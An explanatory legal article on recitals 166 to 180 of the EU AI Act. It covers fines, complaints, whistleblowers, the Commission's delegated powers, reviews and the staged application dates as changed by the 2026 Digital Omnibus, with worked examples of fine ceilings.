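# The closing recitals of the EU AI Act: fines, complaints, explanations, whistleblowers, review and application dates

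## What the closing recitals are and what legal force they have

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its 113 articles and its annexes contain the binding rules. The preamble has 180 numbered paragraphs, called recitals, in which the legislature gives its reasons. The last fifteen, recitals 166 to 180, mostly cover fines, complaints, explanations of decisions, whistleblowers, the European Commission's powers to adjust the rules, periodic reviews and the dates when each part starts to apply.

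The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, rewrote many of the Act's articles but left the original recitals unchanged. Some recitals therefore explain rules that have since changed.

### What the Act regulates and who enforces it

*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* (Smuha, 2025), a legal scholar's introduction to the text, describes the Act as essentially product safety legislation. The Act treats AI systems as products that must be safe and sets stricter requirements for those that pose greater risks.

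Article 5 prohibits practices such as social scoring and scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, lists nine. Eight bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect in December 2026.

The Act allows high-risk AI systems under strict conditions. A system is high-risk either because Annex III lists its use, such as sorting CVs or scoring loan applicants, or because it is a product covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as a medical device, or a safety component of such a product. Most of the duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The provider must manage risks, control the quality of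 its data, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. The deployer, such as a bank or employer that uses the system professionally, has duties of its own.

Transparency duties cover chatbots and synthetic images, sound, video and text, among other things. Other rules apply to general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' systems. Providers of these models must document them, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models that pose a "systemic risk" have extra duties, including adversarial testing and reporting serious incidents. For most other AI systems, the Act requires little more than that providers and deployers support their staff's understanding of AI.

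Enforcement is split between national and European bodies. In each member state, a market surveillance authority checks AI systems on the market, receives complaints and takes enforcement measures. The Commission supervises providers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. Under Article 3(47), a reference to the AI Office is a reference to the Commission. Since July 2026 the AI Office has also supervised certain AI systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' own data protection authority, supervises the AI systems those institutions use. The Court of Justice of the European Union reviews the Commission's decisions and can cancel, reduce or increase its fines.

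### Recitals and articles

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the legislature to state the reasons for its acts, and it does so in the recitals. Recitals are worded differently from articles. Recital 168 states that member states "should" lay down effective penalties, but only Article 99(1), which uses "shall", obliges them to do so.

The leading authority on the legal force of recitals is the European Court of Justice's *Nilsson & Ors* (1998). A Swedish criminal court had asked whether EU law allowed certain national rules on cattle breeding, and one possible justification lay in the preamble to a directive on breeding cattle. The Court rejected it for two reasons, according to the summary of the European Court of Justice's *Case C-162/97*. A preamble "has no binding legal force", so nobody can rely on it as a ground for derogating from the act's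 provisions. The passage in question also did not contradict those provisions.

The second reason shows that the Court did read the preamble before setting the argument aside. Recitals are not binding, but they are evidence of what the legislature meant. As *Recitals*, an independent online guide to the Act, explains, courts and regulators turn to recitals when an article's wording can be read in more than one way.

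Recital 177 shows how a recital can clarify an article. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to older high-risk systems only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". Article 3 of the 2024 text does not define "significant change", but in recital 177 the legislature explains that the phrase is equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) does define. A court can apply that definition to Article 111(2) without departing from the article's wording.

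The same recital also shows the limits of this help. It refers to changes in "design or intended purpose", whereas Article 111(2) mentions only design. Suppose a provider sold a CV-sorting system before the high-risk rules applied and later offers it, without changing its code, for deciding on promotions. If the recital governed, the new purpose would bring the system under the Act. A court could perhaps reach that result by reading "designs" broadly, since the definition of substantial modification includes a change of intended purpose. But if it concluded that "designs" cannot cover a change of purpose, *Nilsson* would prevent it from using the recital to extend the article to such changes. The 2026 amendment does not settle the question, since recital 39 of the Digital Omnibus again refers only to changes of design.

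Recital 179, which gives the Act's timetable, is clearly out of date. The European Commission's *Recital 179*, a page on the official AI Act Service Desk, still has the original wording, which says the Regulation "should apply from 2 August 2026", with earlier dates for the prohibitions, the general-purpose models and the penalties. The recital sets no later date for high-risk systems, but Article 113, as amended, now does. The main high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I.

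A bank that uses an AI system to score loan applicants, an Annex III use, must meet the high-risk duties of a deployer from December 2027. Someone who read only recital 179 would think these duties started in August 2026, but the date in Article 113 prevails because the article is binding and the recital is not.

Recital 179 is only partly out of date, though. The Digital Omnibus changed the dates of only particular rules, and in its recital 40 the European Parliament and Council confirm that the general date of application remains 2 August 2026. Recital 179 was also incomplete from the start, because it did not mention that the 2024 version of the Act delayed the rules for Annex I products until August 2027.

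The reasons for the current law are therefore in two preambles, the 180 recitals of the 2024 Act and the 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus. Where the Omnibus changed an article, its recitals give the reasons for the current version.

### The fifteen recitals and their articles

Eleven of the closing recitals each have one or two articles that turn their subject into law. The other four do not, although recital 166 comes close.

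| Recital | Subject | Article of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| 166 | General product safety law as a safety net for systems that are not high-risk | No article of its own; compare Article 2(9) |
| 167 | Confidentiality of information that authorities and others obtain | 78 |
| 168 | Penalties in the member states; fines on EU institutions | 99 and 100 |
| 169 | Fines on providers of general-purpose AI models | 101 |
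| 170 | Right to complain to a market surveillance authority | 85 |
| 171 | Right to an explanation of certain decisions | 86 |
| 172 | Protection of whistleblowers | 87 |
| 173 | Delegated acts, by which the Commission supplements or amends non-essential parts of the Act | 97 |
| 174 | Evaluation and review of the Act | 112 |
| 175 | Implementing acts, by which the Commission sets uniform conditions for applying the Act | 98 |
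| 176 | Why the EU legislates and not the member states | None; Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union |
| 177 | Systems already on the market | 111 |
| 178 | Voluntary compliance before the rules apply | None |
| 179 | Dates of application | 113 |
| 180 | Consultation of the data protection bodies | None; Article 42 of Regulation (EU) 2018/1725 |

Unofficial indexes can mislead here. *Recitals* labels recital 166 "Codes for non-high-risk products", but codes of conduct are the subject of recital 165.

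### Product safety and confidentiality

Recital 166 states that AI systems related to products should be safe even if they are not high-risk and so need not meet the high-risk requirements. It describes Regulation (EU) 2023/988, the EU's general product safety law, as a "safety net" for these systems. The duty to sell safe products comes from that regulation, and the recital does not itself make the regulation apply. Article 2(9) of the AI Act provides that the Act does not affect EU rules on consumer protection and product safety.

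General product safety law has become more important as a safety net since the amendment, because the legislature has narrowed the criteria for classing AI systems as high-risk. Under the new Article 6(1a), an AI function that serves only user assistance, convenience or performance, with no bearing on safety, is not a safety component. For example, an AI function that merely suggests a programme to the owner of a household appliance will normally stay outside the high-risk rules. If the appliance turns out to be dangerous, the authorities must act under general product safety law, or under a more specific safety law where one covers the risk. However, under Article 6(1b), a system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component.

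The Act gives authorities wide access to companies' information. Inspectors from the AI Office, for example, may enter business premises, examine data and take copies. To balance this access, recital 167 says that everyone involved in applying the Act should protect intellectual property, trade secrets and confidential business information. They should also protect national security, classified information, the integrity of criminal and administrative proceedings, and the effective implementation of the Act. Article 78 makes confidentiality a binding duty.

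Under the 2026 amendment, a company may see the AI Office's file when the Office is preparing a decision against it. The two sides negotiate the terms of access, which must respect business secrets, and if they cannot agree, the Office sets the terms. The company has no right to see confidential information or the authorities' internal papers, including their letters to one another. Under Article 75d(2), the Office may disclose and use any information it needs to prove an infringement, even if it is confidential. The Office must also publish its decisions, with the names of the parties and any penalty.

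### Why the EU legislates

Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union sets two conditions for laws of this kind. The principle of subsidiarity allows the Union to act only where the member states cannot sufficiently achieve the aim themselves and the Union can achieve it better. The principle of proportionality allows the Union to do no more than the aim requires. In recital 176, the legislature says the Act meets both conditions, citing the "scale or effects of the action".

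The recital makes a thin argument in close to standard wording, and the main reasoning is in recital 3. Some member states had begun to explore their own AI rules, and the legislature feared that diverging rules would split the internal market and leave companies unsure of the law. Smuha considers this fear one of the two main motives for the Act, along with gaps in the existing protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. It is a plausible case for a single law, since software crosses borders so easily. The Act still leaves national security to the member states, and Article 2(11) lets them keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers.

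The claim that the Act is proportionate has held up less well. In 2024 the legislature stated that the Act did not go beyond what was necessary, but in the Digital Omnibus it acknowledged a compliance burden "heavier than expected". It blamed this mainly on late technical standards and late preparations in the member states, which is a criticism of the timetable more than of the rules. However, it also found fault with Article 4, which had required companies to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The legislature found this duty unsuitable for some companies and especially burdensome for smaller ones, and replaced it with a duty to support the development of AI literacy.

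### Early compliance and the data protection bodies

Recital 178, a single sentence, encourages providers of high-risk systems to start complying voluntarily during the transitional period. No article of the Act corresponds to it, so a provider that ignores it breaks no rule. The Commission pursues this aim mainly through the AI Pact, a voluntary initiative that invites companies from Europe and beyond to meet the Act's key obligations early. The Pact is broader than the recital because it is also open to deployers. Because the recital contains no date, its encouragement applies until the new, later deadlines.

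A provider that wants to test a recruitment system for ethnic bias may need data on ethnicity, which EU data protection law strictly protects as a special category. Since 2026, Article 4a has allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, is inadequate for the task. They must also secure the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. According to recital 9 of the Digital Omnibus, the legislature made this permission available early so that providers could prepare lawfully for the high-risk requirements.

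Recital 180, the last in the preamble, records that the European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Data Protection Board (which brings together the national data protection authorities) delivered a joint opinion on 18 June 2021. EU law requires this kind of consultation on proposals that affect personal data, but the opinion does not bind the legislature, and the recital does not indicate how far Parliament and the Council followed it.

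The two bodies gave the opinion in recital 180 on the Commission's draft, only two months after its publication. As Smuha points out, that draft contained no rules on general-purpose AI models. The legislature added those rules, one of the main parts of the final Act, during the negotiations, after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The two bodies delivered a second joint opinion, on the Digital Omnibus, on 20 January 2026. According to Mondaq, a legal news service, they supported streamlining the Act's application but called for stronger safeguards for fundamental rights.

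## Application dates, delegated powers and reviews

The AI Act applies in stages. Article 113 sets the dates, and the legislature gave its reasons for them in recital 179. The Digital Omnibus postponed the largest stage, the rules for high-risk systems, six days before it was due to begin. In the table below, most of the original dates come from the 2024 text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, and the current dates match the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

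| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| General provisions and the original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose AI models, governance, notified bodies, and penalties other than fines on providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| General date of application, including transparency duties and fines on providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
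| Two new prohibitions, on non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| At least one regulatory sandbox (a supervised test environment) in operation per member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
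| High-risk systems in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus treats machinery as a special case among the Annex I products. Most of the Act no longer applies to it directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching AI requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

### The reasons for the stages

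The legislature put the prohibitions first because it considered the risks of those practices unacceptable. The prohibitions applied six months before the chapter on penalties, so during that time a company could break a ban without risking a fine under the Act. The legislature accepted in recital 179 that the bans would take full effect only once enforcement was in place, but it wanted them to influence "other procedures, such as in civil law" in the meantime. For example, someone harmed by social scoring could already argue before a national court that the practice was illegal, although the chances of compensation would depend on national law.

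In practice, the gap between the bans and their enforcement was eighteen months rather than six. The legal basis for fines applied from August 2025, but authorities did not get their powers to investigate until a year later. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first annual review of the prohibited and high-risk uses, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement for the prohibitions.

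The rules on notified bodies, which certify some high-risk systems before sale, and on the supervisory structure applied from August 2025 so that both would be working before the high-risk rules took effect. The duties on general-purpose models applied from the same date because companies were developing and adopting these models so quickly. The Commission could not fine providers of these models until August 2026, and recital 179 does not explain the extra year.

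### The making of the Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, after holding a public consultation, a call for evidence, a panel of smaller companies, and a "reality check" in which stakeholders described their experience with the Act. The Commission concluded that implementation problems could jeopardise the start of key provisions.

Parliament and the Council then had to agree before 2 August 2026 to stop the Annex III rules from applying on the original date. This left little time for extensive changes. Agence Europe's *Revision of AI Act* reports that the first draft of Parliament's report made only minor amendments to the proposal, which the member states had already severely restricted. However, the final law added the two new prohibitions, which the Commission had not proposed.

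Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council approved it on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, the third day after publication. EU laws normally enter into force on the twentieth day, but Parliament and the Council cited the "imminent general application" of the AI Act as the reason for urgency.

### The dispute over delay

The case for delay was that the technical standards and many national authorities were late. A harmonised standard is a technical specification that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

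According to *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, the Commission requested the standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By 21 October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

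Standards are voluntary, so providers could have complied without them. But each would have had to work out for itself how to show, for instance, that its training data was good enough, and might have had to redo the work when the standard appeared. In recital 40 of the Omnibus, the legislature therefore justified the delay by citing the risk of a "significant increase in implementation costs". Banks, whose credit-scoring systems fall under Annex III, welcomed the delay (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*), but from August 2026 they still had to tell customers about their chatbots.

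The Commission had proposed a more flexible timetable than the one the legislature adopted. Under the proposal, the Commission would first confirm that standards and other support were sufficiently available, and the high-risk rules would then apply after a transition period (six months for Annex III). According to the Commission's published answers to common questions, the Annex III rules would start no more than 16 months late and the Annex I rules no more than 12 months late, with or without standards.

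Parliament and the Council turned those outer limits into fixed dates, which ruled out an earlier start. Under the Commission's proposal, the Annex III rules would have applied from July 2027 if the Commission had confirmed in January 2027 that the standards were ready. Such an early start was perhaps unlikely anyway, since only one standard had been published by October 2026. The fixed dates also let companies plan.

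The fixed dates do not solve the problem of what happens if standards are still missing in December 2027. In recital 40, the legislature states only that the Commission should have the supporting measures ready in time. The legislature was stricter than the Commission on marking AI-generated content, cutting the proposed grace period for older systems from six months to four.

The delay mainly disadvantages the people whom high-risk systems assess. Until December 2027 a job applicant cannot rely on the Act's requirements for bias testing or human oversight, and the delay also affects the right to an explanation. The legislature maintained in recital 2 of the Omnibus that it was not reducing the level of protection. That is fair for many of the high-risk requirements, whose content is largely unchanged, but hard to defend for the sixteen months in which they do not apply.

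The EU's two data protection bodies had asked for stronger safeguards before the Omnibus became law. In November 2026, after it had passed, civil society organisations were still urging EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. A month earlier, Uuk had reported criticism of the Commission over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement (*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). If that criticism is right, more time alone will not make the authorities ready.

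*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) makes the opposite objection, that the demands on high-risk systems are excessive and the Omnibus is "more cosmetic than real", a way for Brussels to gain time. On this view, companies will face much the same burden in December 2027 as they would have faced in August 2026.

The missing standards justify some delay, but they are a weaker reason for postponing every high-risk duty by the same sixteen months. For example, the Omnibus postponed an employer's duty to tell its workers that it is about to use a high-risk system on them, even though the employer does not need a technical standard to do so.

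### Systems already on the market

The delay has a lasting effect through Article 111, which covers systems already on the market before the rules applied. The legislature treated these systems leniently to provide legal certainty, time to adapt and continuity of use (recital 177). An older high-risk system comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after a cut-off date, which the Omnibus moved along with the application dates.

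Suppose a company first sells a tool that ranks job applicants in January 2027. Recruitment is an Annex III use. Under the original dates, the high-risk rules would have applied from August 2026, so the company would have had to comply before its first sale. Under the amended Article 111(2), the cut-off for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027. The tool will already be on the market by then, so it will stay exempt after that date unless its design changes significantly. A competitor that launches a similar tool in January 2028 must comply from the start.

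The exemption can also cover copies that the company sells later. EU product law normally treats each unit of a product separately, so a copy sold in 2029 would count as new. But the legislature explained in recital 39 of the Omnibus that the grace period covers a "type and model" of system. Once the company has lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off, it may keep selling the same tool to new customers as long as the design stays the same. The words "type and model" do not appear in Article 111(2) itself, and the recital does not bind courts. A court could therefore treat each copy separately, though it would be departing from the legislature's stated intention.

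If the company rebuilds the ranking model in October 2027, it keeps the exemption, because only changes from 2 December 2027 onwards count. If it rebuilds the model in March 2028 and the change is significant, it must meet all the high-risk requirements, including the conformity assessment, which checks that a system complies with the Act before it goes on sale. Companies therefore have a reason to launch before the cut-off and then leave the design alone, even where a redesign would make the tool fairer or more accurate.

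It may be difficult to decide which changes are significant. The legislature equated the term with "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines partly by whether the provider foresaw the change in its initial conformity assessment. A tool from January 2027 may never have had such an assessment, so the decision will probably depend mostly on the other part of the definition, whether the change affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

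If the tool is intended for public authorities, its provider and the authorities using it must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. The legislature justified this exception in recital 177 by the need for public accountability. The April 2026 version of the Commission's answers to common questions gave the date as 31 December 2030, but that is the deadline for AI components of the EU's own large-scale IT systems, such as its border databases. The prohibitions in Article 5 have no exemption for older systems, so a recruitment tool that uses a banned practice is illegal regardless of when it was first sold.

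Older general-purpose models get less favourable treatment, because a provider that placed one on the market before 2 August 2025 must make it comply with the Act by 2 August 2027, whether or not the provider changes the model.

### Delegated acts

The legislature expected the technology to change faster than the law, so it let the Commission adjust parts of the Act by delegated act, without new legislation. Recital 173 gives the reasons for these powers, and Article 97 sets their limits.

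The Commission's most important delegated power is to amend the list of high-risk uses in Annex III. It may add a use if it falls within one of the annex's eight areas and poses a risk at least equal to that of the uses already there. It may remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, provided that the overall level of protection does not fall. Adding a ninth area or changing the prohibitions in Article 5 requires ordinary legislation. The Commission can also change the computing threshold above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. *EU AI Act AI Office responsibilities infographic* (Mohrs and Zenner, 2024) lists another power, to amend the conditions under which a system with an Annex III use escapes the high-risk classification.

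Suppose the Commission wants to add AI tools that landlords use to screen tenants to the list of high-risk uses. It must consult experts from the member states, then notify Parliament and the Council once it has adopted the act. Either can block the act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.

Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's delegated powers at any time. The powers run for five years from 1 August 2024, and the Commission must report on their use at least nine months before the period ends, or by about November 2028. They renew automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the end.

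The Omnibus added two powers, which last five years from 27 July 2026. Under Article 2(13), the Commission can limit some of the high-risk requirements for products in Section A of Annex I where the products' own safety law protects people at least as well. For example, if medical device law already required equivalent risk management, the Commission could relieve manufacturers of the corresponding duty in the AI Act. The limitation must not lower the overall level of protection. The Commission must adopt the acts limiting these requirements by 2 August 2027.

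The other new power, in Article 30(2), lets the Commission add, withdraw or move codes in Annex XIV as the technology changes. The annex now lists codes that describe which kinds of AI system a notified body is competent to assess, including codes for remote biometric identification and for emerging technologies such as AI agents.

The Commission does not appear to have used its power to amend Annex III. In its May 2026 review, it still treated the list as the one Parliament and the Council had drawn up, and it proposed no changes.

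### Implementing acts

Implementing acts deal with matters such as procedures and common rules. Recital 175 justifies the Commission's power to adopt them by the need for uniform conditions. Under Article 98, a committee of member state representatives controls these acts, and Parliament has no veto. In the examination procedure to which that article refers, the committee votes by qualified majority. The Commission adopts a draft if the committee approves it. If the committee rejects the draft, the Commission can amend it or appeal, but cannot adopt it as it stands.

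The Commission has adopted at least two implementing acts under the AI Act. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454 set up the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office, and Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 is part of the rules on fines.

In 2026 the legislature removed or narrowed three of the implementing powers, on the ground that the Commission should impose uniform conditions only where strictly necessary:

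- Under Article 56(6), the Commission could approve a code of practice for general-purpose models and give it general validity across the EU. It now assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes the result.
- Under Article 50(7), it could approve codes on marking and labelling AI-generated content. It now assesses these too, and may impose common rules by implementing act only if it finds a code inadequate.
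- Under Article 72(3), it had to prescribe a template for the plans by which providers monitor high-risk systems after sale. As Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains, it must now issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027 instead. Providers still need a plan.

Losing the approval power changes little for companies that sign a code, because a code never gave them the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard gives. Providers of general-purpose models may still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The Omnibus also created new implementing powers, including one over companies' access to the AI Office's files, so the overall reduction in these powers is modest.

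### The reviews under Article 112

In recital 174 the legislature justified regular reviews by the speed of technological change. The European Commission's *Article 112* contains the full programme. Once a year, the Commission must assess whether to amend Annex III or the list of prohibitions. The larger evaluations begin later:

| First deadline | What the Commission must review | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
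| 2 August 2028 | The areas in Annex III, the transparency duties and the system of supervision | Every four years |
| 2 August 2028 | The powers and resources of the AI Office | No |
| 2 August 2028 | Standards for energy-efficient general-purpose models | Every four years |
| 2 August 2028 | Voluntary codes of conduct for systems that are not high-risk | Every three years |
| 2 August 2029 | The Act as a whole, including the possible need for an EU agency | Every four years |
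| 2 August 2031 | Enforcement of the Act | No |

The Commission carried out the first annual review but reported on it late. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the Commission did not send its findings to Parliament and the Council until 20 May 2026. It had gathered most of the evidence a year earlier. It consulted the member states in May and June 2025, received 547 responses to a public consultation that summer and examined 3,791 incidents recorded in an OECD database between January 2024 and May 2025. The next assessment was due before the end of 2026.

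Almost half of the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, and the Commission examined about 30% of them in more detail. It found one potential gap in the prohibitions. The existing bans on manipulation and exploitation did not cover systems that generate sexual deepfakes of real people or child sexual abuse material, because these systems do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. Parliament voted for the new prohibitions less than four weeks after the report, when the negotiations were far advanced, so the review supported the change more than it prompted it.

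The Commission recommended no amendment to Annex III. It put several uses under observation, including AI companions and therapy chatbots, tenant screening and debt collection. One member state wanted to add systems that decide on permits such as driving and firearms licences, but the Commission found little evidence for this. Two months later, in recital 9 of the Omnibus, the legislature explained why more companies should be able to test for bias and used tools for assessing permit and licence applications as its example of harmful bias.

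The Commission acknowledged the weaknesses of this evidence. The database relies largely on media reports from around the world, and its summaries are often too short to classify an incident under the Act. There was also little experience of the law, because the high-risk rules did not yet apply and authorities had not begun to enforce the prohibitions.

The larger evaluations will also have less experience to draw on, because the Omnibus postponed the high-risk dates but not the review dates. By the deadline of 2 August 2028, the Annex III duties will have applied for eight months, rather than the two years the original timetable allowed. The Annex I duties start that same day, so the Commission will have no experience of them, rather than a year's.

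Eight months is a generous estimate. If the Commission again needs a year between collecting its evidence and publishing its findings, it will finish collecting it before the Annex III duties begin. Many of the systems in use in early 2028 will also be older ones that Article 111 exempts. The Commission will have better evidence for its review of the whole Act in August 2029, when the Annex III duties will have applied for twenty months and the Annex I duties for twelve.

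## Fines on companies and public bodies

Four kinds of authority can impose fines under the AI Act. Which one is responsible depends on who broke the rules and what kind of AI was involved.

| Who imposes the fine | On whom | Highest ceiling | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| National authorities or courts | Most providers and deployers of AI systems | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | 99 |
| AI Office | Companies behind certain AI systems, such as a chatbot that runs on the company's own model | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | 75c |
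| Commission | Providers of general-purpose AI models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | 101 |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | EU institutions and bodies | €1.5 million | 100 |

The legislature left most penalties to the member states. But it set common upper limits to "strengthen and harmonise" them, as the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 168* shows.

### National fines and their ceilings

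The amended Article 99, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* reproduces, has three ceilings. Each combines a fixed sum with a percentage of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year:

- €35 million or 7% for a prohibited practice
- €15 million or 3% for breaches of the main duties of providers, deployers, importers, distributors and notified bodies, including the transparency duties
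- €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities or notified bodies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information

The maximum fine for a large company is a fixed amount or a percentage of its turnover, whichever is higher, while an SME (a micro, small or medium-sized enterprise) faces the lower of the two. Through Article 99(6a), the Digital Omnibus extended the lower maximum to small mid-cap companies (SMCs), which are one size larger than SMEs, but not for prohibited practices.

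| Company | Prohibited practice | Breach of high-risk duties | Misleading information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company, turnover €2 billion | €140 million | €60 million | €20 million |
| SMC, turnover €120 million | €35 million | €3.6 million | €1.2 million |
| SME, turnover €8 million | €560,000 | €240,000 | €80,000 |

Suppose each of these companies uses a prohibited practice. The large company's ceiling is 7% of turnover, or €140 million, because that is more than €35 million. The SME's ceiling is also 7% of turnover, or €560,000, because the lower figure applies to SMEs. For the SMC, 7% of turnover is €8.4 million, but the higher figure applies, so its ceiling is €35 million, or 29% of its annual turnover. If the SMC breaches a high-risk duty instead, Article 99(6a) applies and the ceiling is 3% of turnover, or €3.6 million.

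This exposes growing companies to a sudden rise in the maximum fine. An SME with a turnover of €50 million risks at most €3.5 million for a prohibited practice. Once it becomes an SMC, it risks up to €35 million, even if its turnover has barely changed. In recital 6 of the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council wanted to smooth the transition from SME to SMC, but they did not explain this exception. Prohibited practices are the most serious breaches, which might justify a higher ceiling, but SMEs keep the lower one for the same practices.

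### From the ceiling to the actual fine

These figures are maximums, and an authority may impose far less. Under Article 99(1), member states may also provide for warnings and other non-monetary measures. The Act has no minimum fine and no formula. Article 99(7) requires the authority to consider all the relevant circumstances and lists ten factors:

- the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and its consequences, including how many people it affected and how badly
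- fines from other market surveillance authorities for the same breach
- fines under other laws for the same conduct
- the company's size, turnover and market share
- any other aggravating or mitigating factor, such as profit from the breach
- cooperation with the authorities
- the company's degree of responsibility, given its technical and organisational precautions
- how the authorities learned of the breach, and whether the company reported it
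- whether the company acted intentionally or negligently
- what the company did to reduce the harm

For example, the Act bans most uses of AI to infer employees' emotions at work. Suppose two companies, each with a turnover of €2 billion, break this ban. One discovers the problem after a month, stops, and reports itself. The other hides the practice for two years. Both face a maximum fine of €140 million, but the first should receive a much smaller fine.

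Two of the factors concern earlier fines, because the same conduct can break several laws. In recital 168, the legislature called on member states to respect *ne bis in idem*, the principle that nobody should be punished twice for the same offence. The principle matters especially for the new bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, since national criminal law may cover the same conduct. In recital 15 of the Omnibus, the legislature accepted that prosecutors could still bring charges, but only if they respected that principle.

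### Fines by the AI Office on AI systems

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office alone has supervised AI systems within very large online platforms or search engines, and most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or one from the same corporate group. The exceptions include systems in critical infrastructure, systems related to Annex I products, and certain systems that banks, police forces and border authorities provide.

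Different authorities can supervise the seller and the user of a single product. If a company sells a recruitment tool that it has built on its own model, and an unrelated employer uses the tool to reject applicants, the AI Office supervises the seller and a national authority supervises the employer.

The AI Office can open an investigation when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, for instance after a complaint. A national authority can ask the Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will. During the investigation, the company can offer commitments, such as changing how an AI tool ranks applicants. If the Office accepts them, it makes them binding and closes the case. Before finding a breach, the Office must send the company its preliminary findings. If it then finds a breach, it can order the company to comply and impose a fine.

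The Office applies the same ceilings and factors as the national authorities, including the lower ceilings for SMEs and SMCs. However, it can fine a company for breaking any applicable provision of the Act, even one that Article 99(4) does not list. For example, a company that does nothing to support its staff's AI literacy could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. At national level, the penalty for the same breach depends on national law.

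Under Article 75c(5), the Office can also impose periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day until it complies. Suppose a company with an annual turnover of €2 billion refuses to submit to an inspection the Office has ordered. Its average daily turnover is about €5.5 million, so the penalty could be up to about €274,000 a day, or €8.2 million after 30 days.

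This ceiling is poorly worded. It refers to 5% of "the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" per day, which someone could read as 5% of a whole year's turnover for each day of delay. For this company, that would be €100 million a day. That reading is hard to reconcile with the same paragraph's requirement that the payments be proportionate.

### Fines on providers of general-purpose models

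Article 101 gives the Commission a separate power to fine providers of general-purpose models, but only if they acted intentionally or negligently (European Commission, *Article 101*). Under Article 99, intent and negligence are among the ten factors but are not an express condition.

The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act's rules, for failing to answer a request for information or answering it misleadingly, for failing to take measures the Commission has requested, or for refusing access to a model for an evaluation. When setting the amount, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and any commitments the provider has made, including in a code of practice.

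The ceiling for breaches concerning general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with no reduction for small companies. A start-up with a turnover of €8 million could face a fine of up to €15 million, almost twice its turnover. If it breached the duties for a high-risk system instead, its ceiling would be €240,000. The Commission must keep every fine proportionate, so a fine near the €15 million ceiling is unlikely for such a company, though legally possible.

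Article 101 refers in passing to periodic penalty payments but does not give the Commission the power to impose them. The rules of procedure also mention them, but those rules are an implementing act, which can hardly create a penalty that the Act does not provide for. The Commission therefore seems to have a weaker means of pressure against a model provider that refuses to cooperate than against the operator of an AI system.

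### A case against a model provider

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out the procedure for these fines. It entered into force in August 2026, shortly after the Commission gained the power to impose the fines.

Suppose the Commission suspects that a provider with a turnover of €2 billion has failed to assess whether its model could carry out cyberattacks. The maximum fine would be €60 million. The Commission would probably begin by asking for documents and information, which it can do without first opening formal proceedings.

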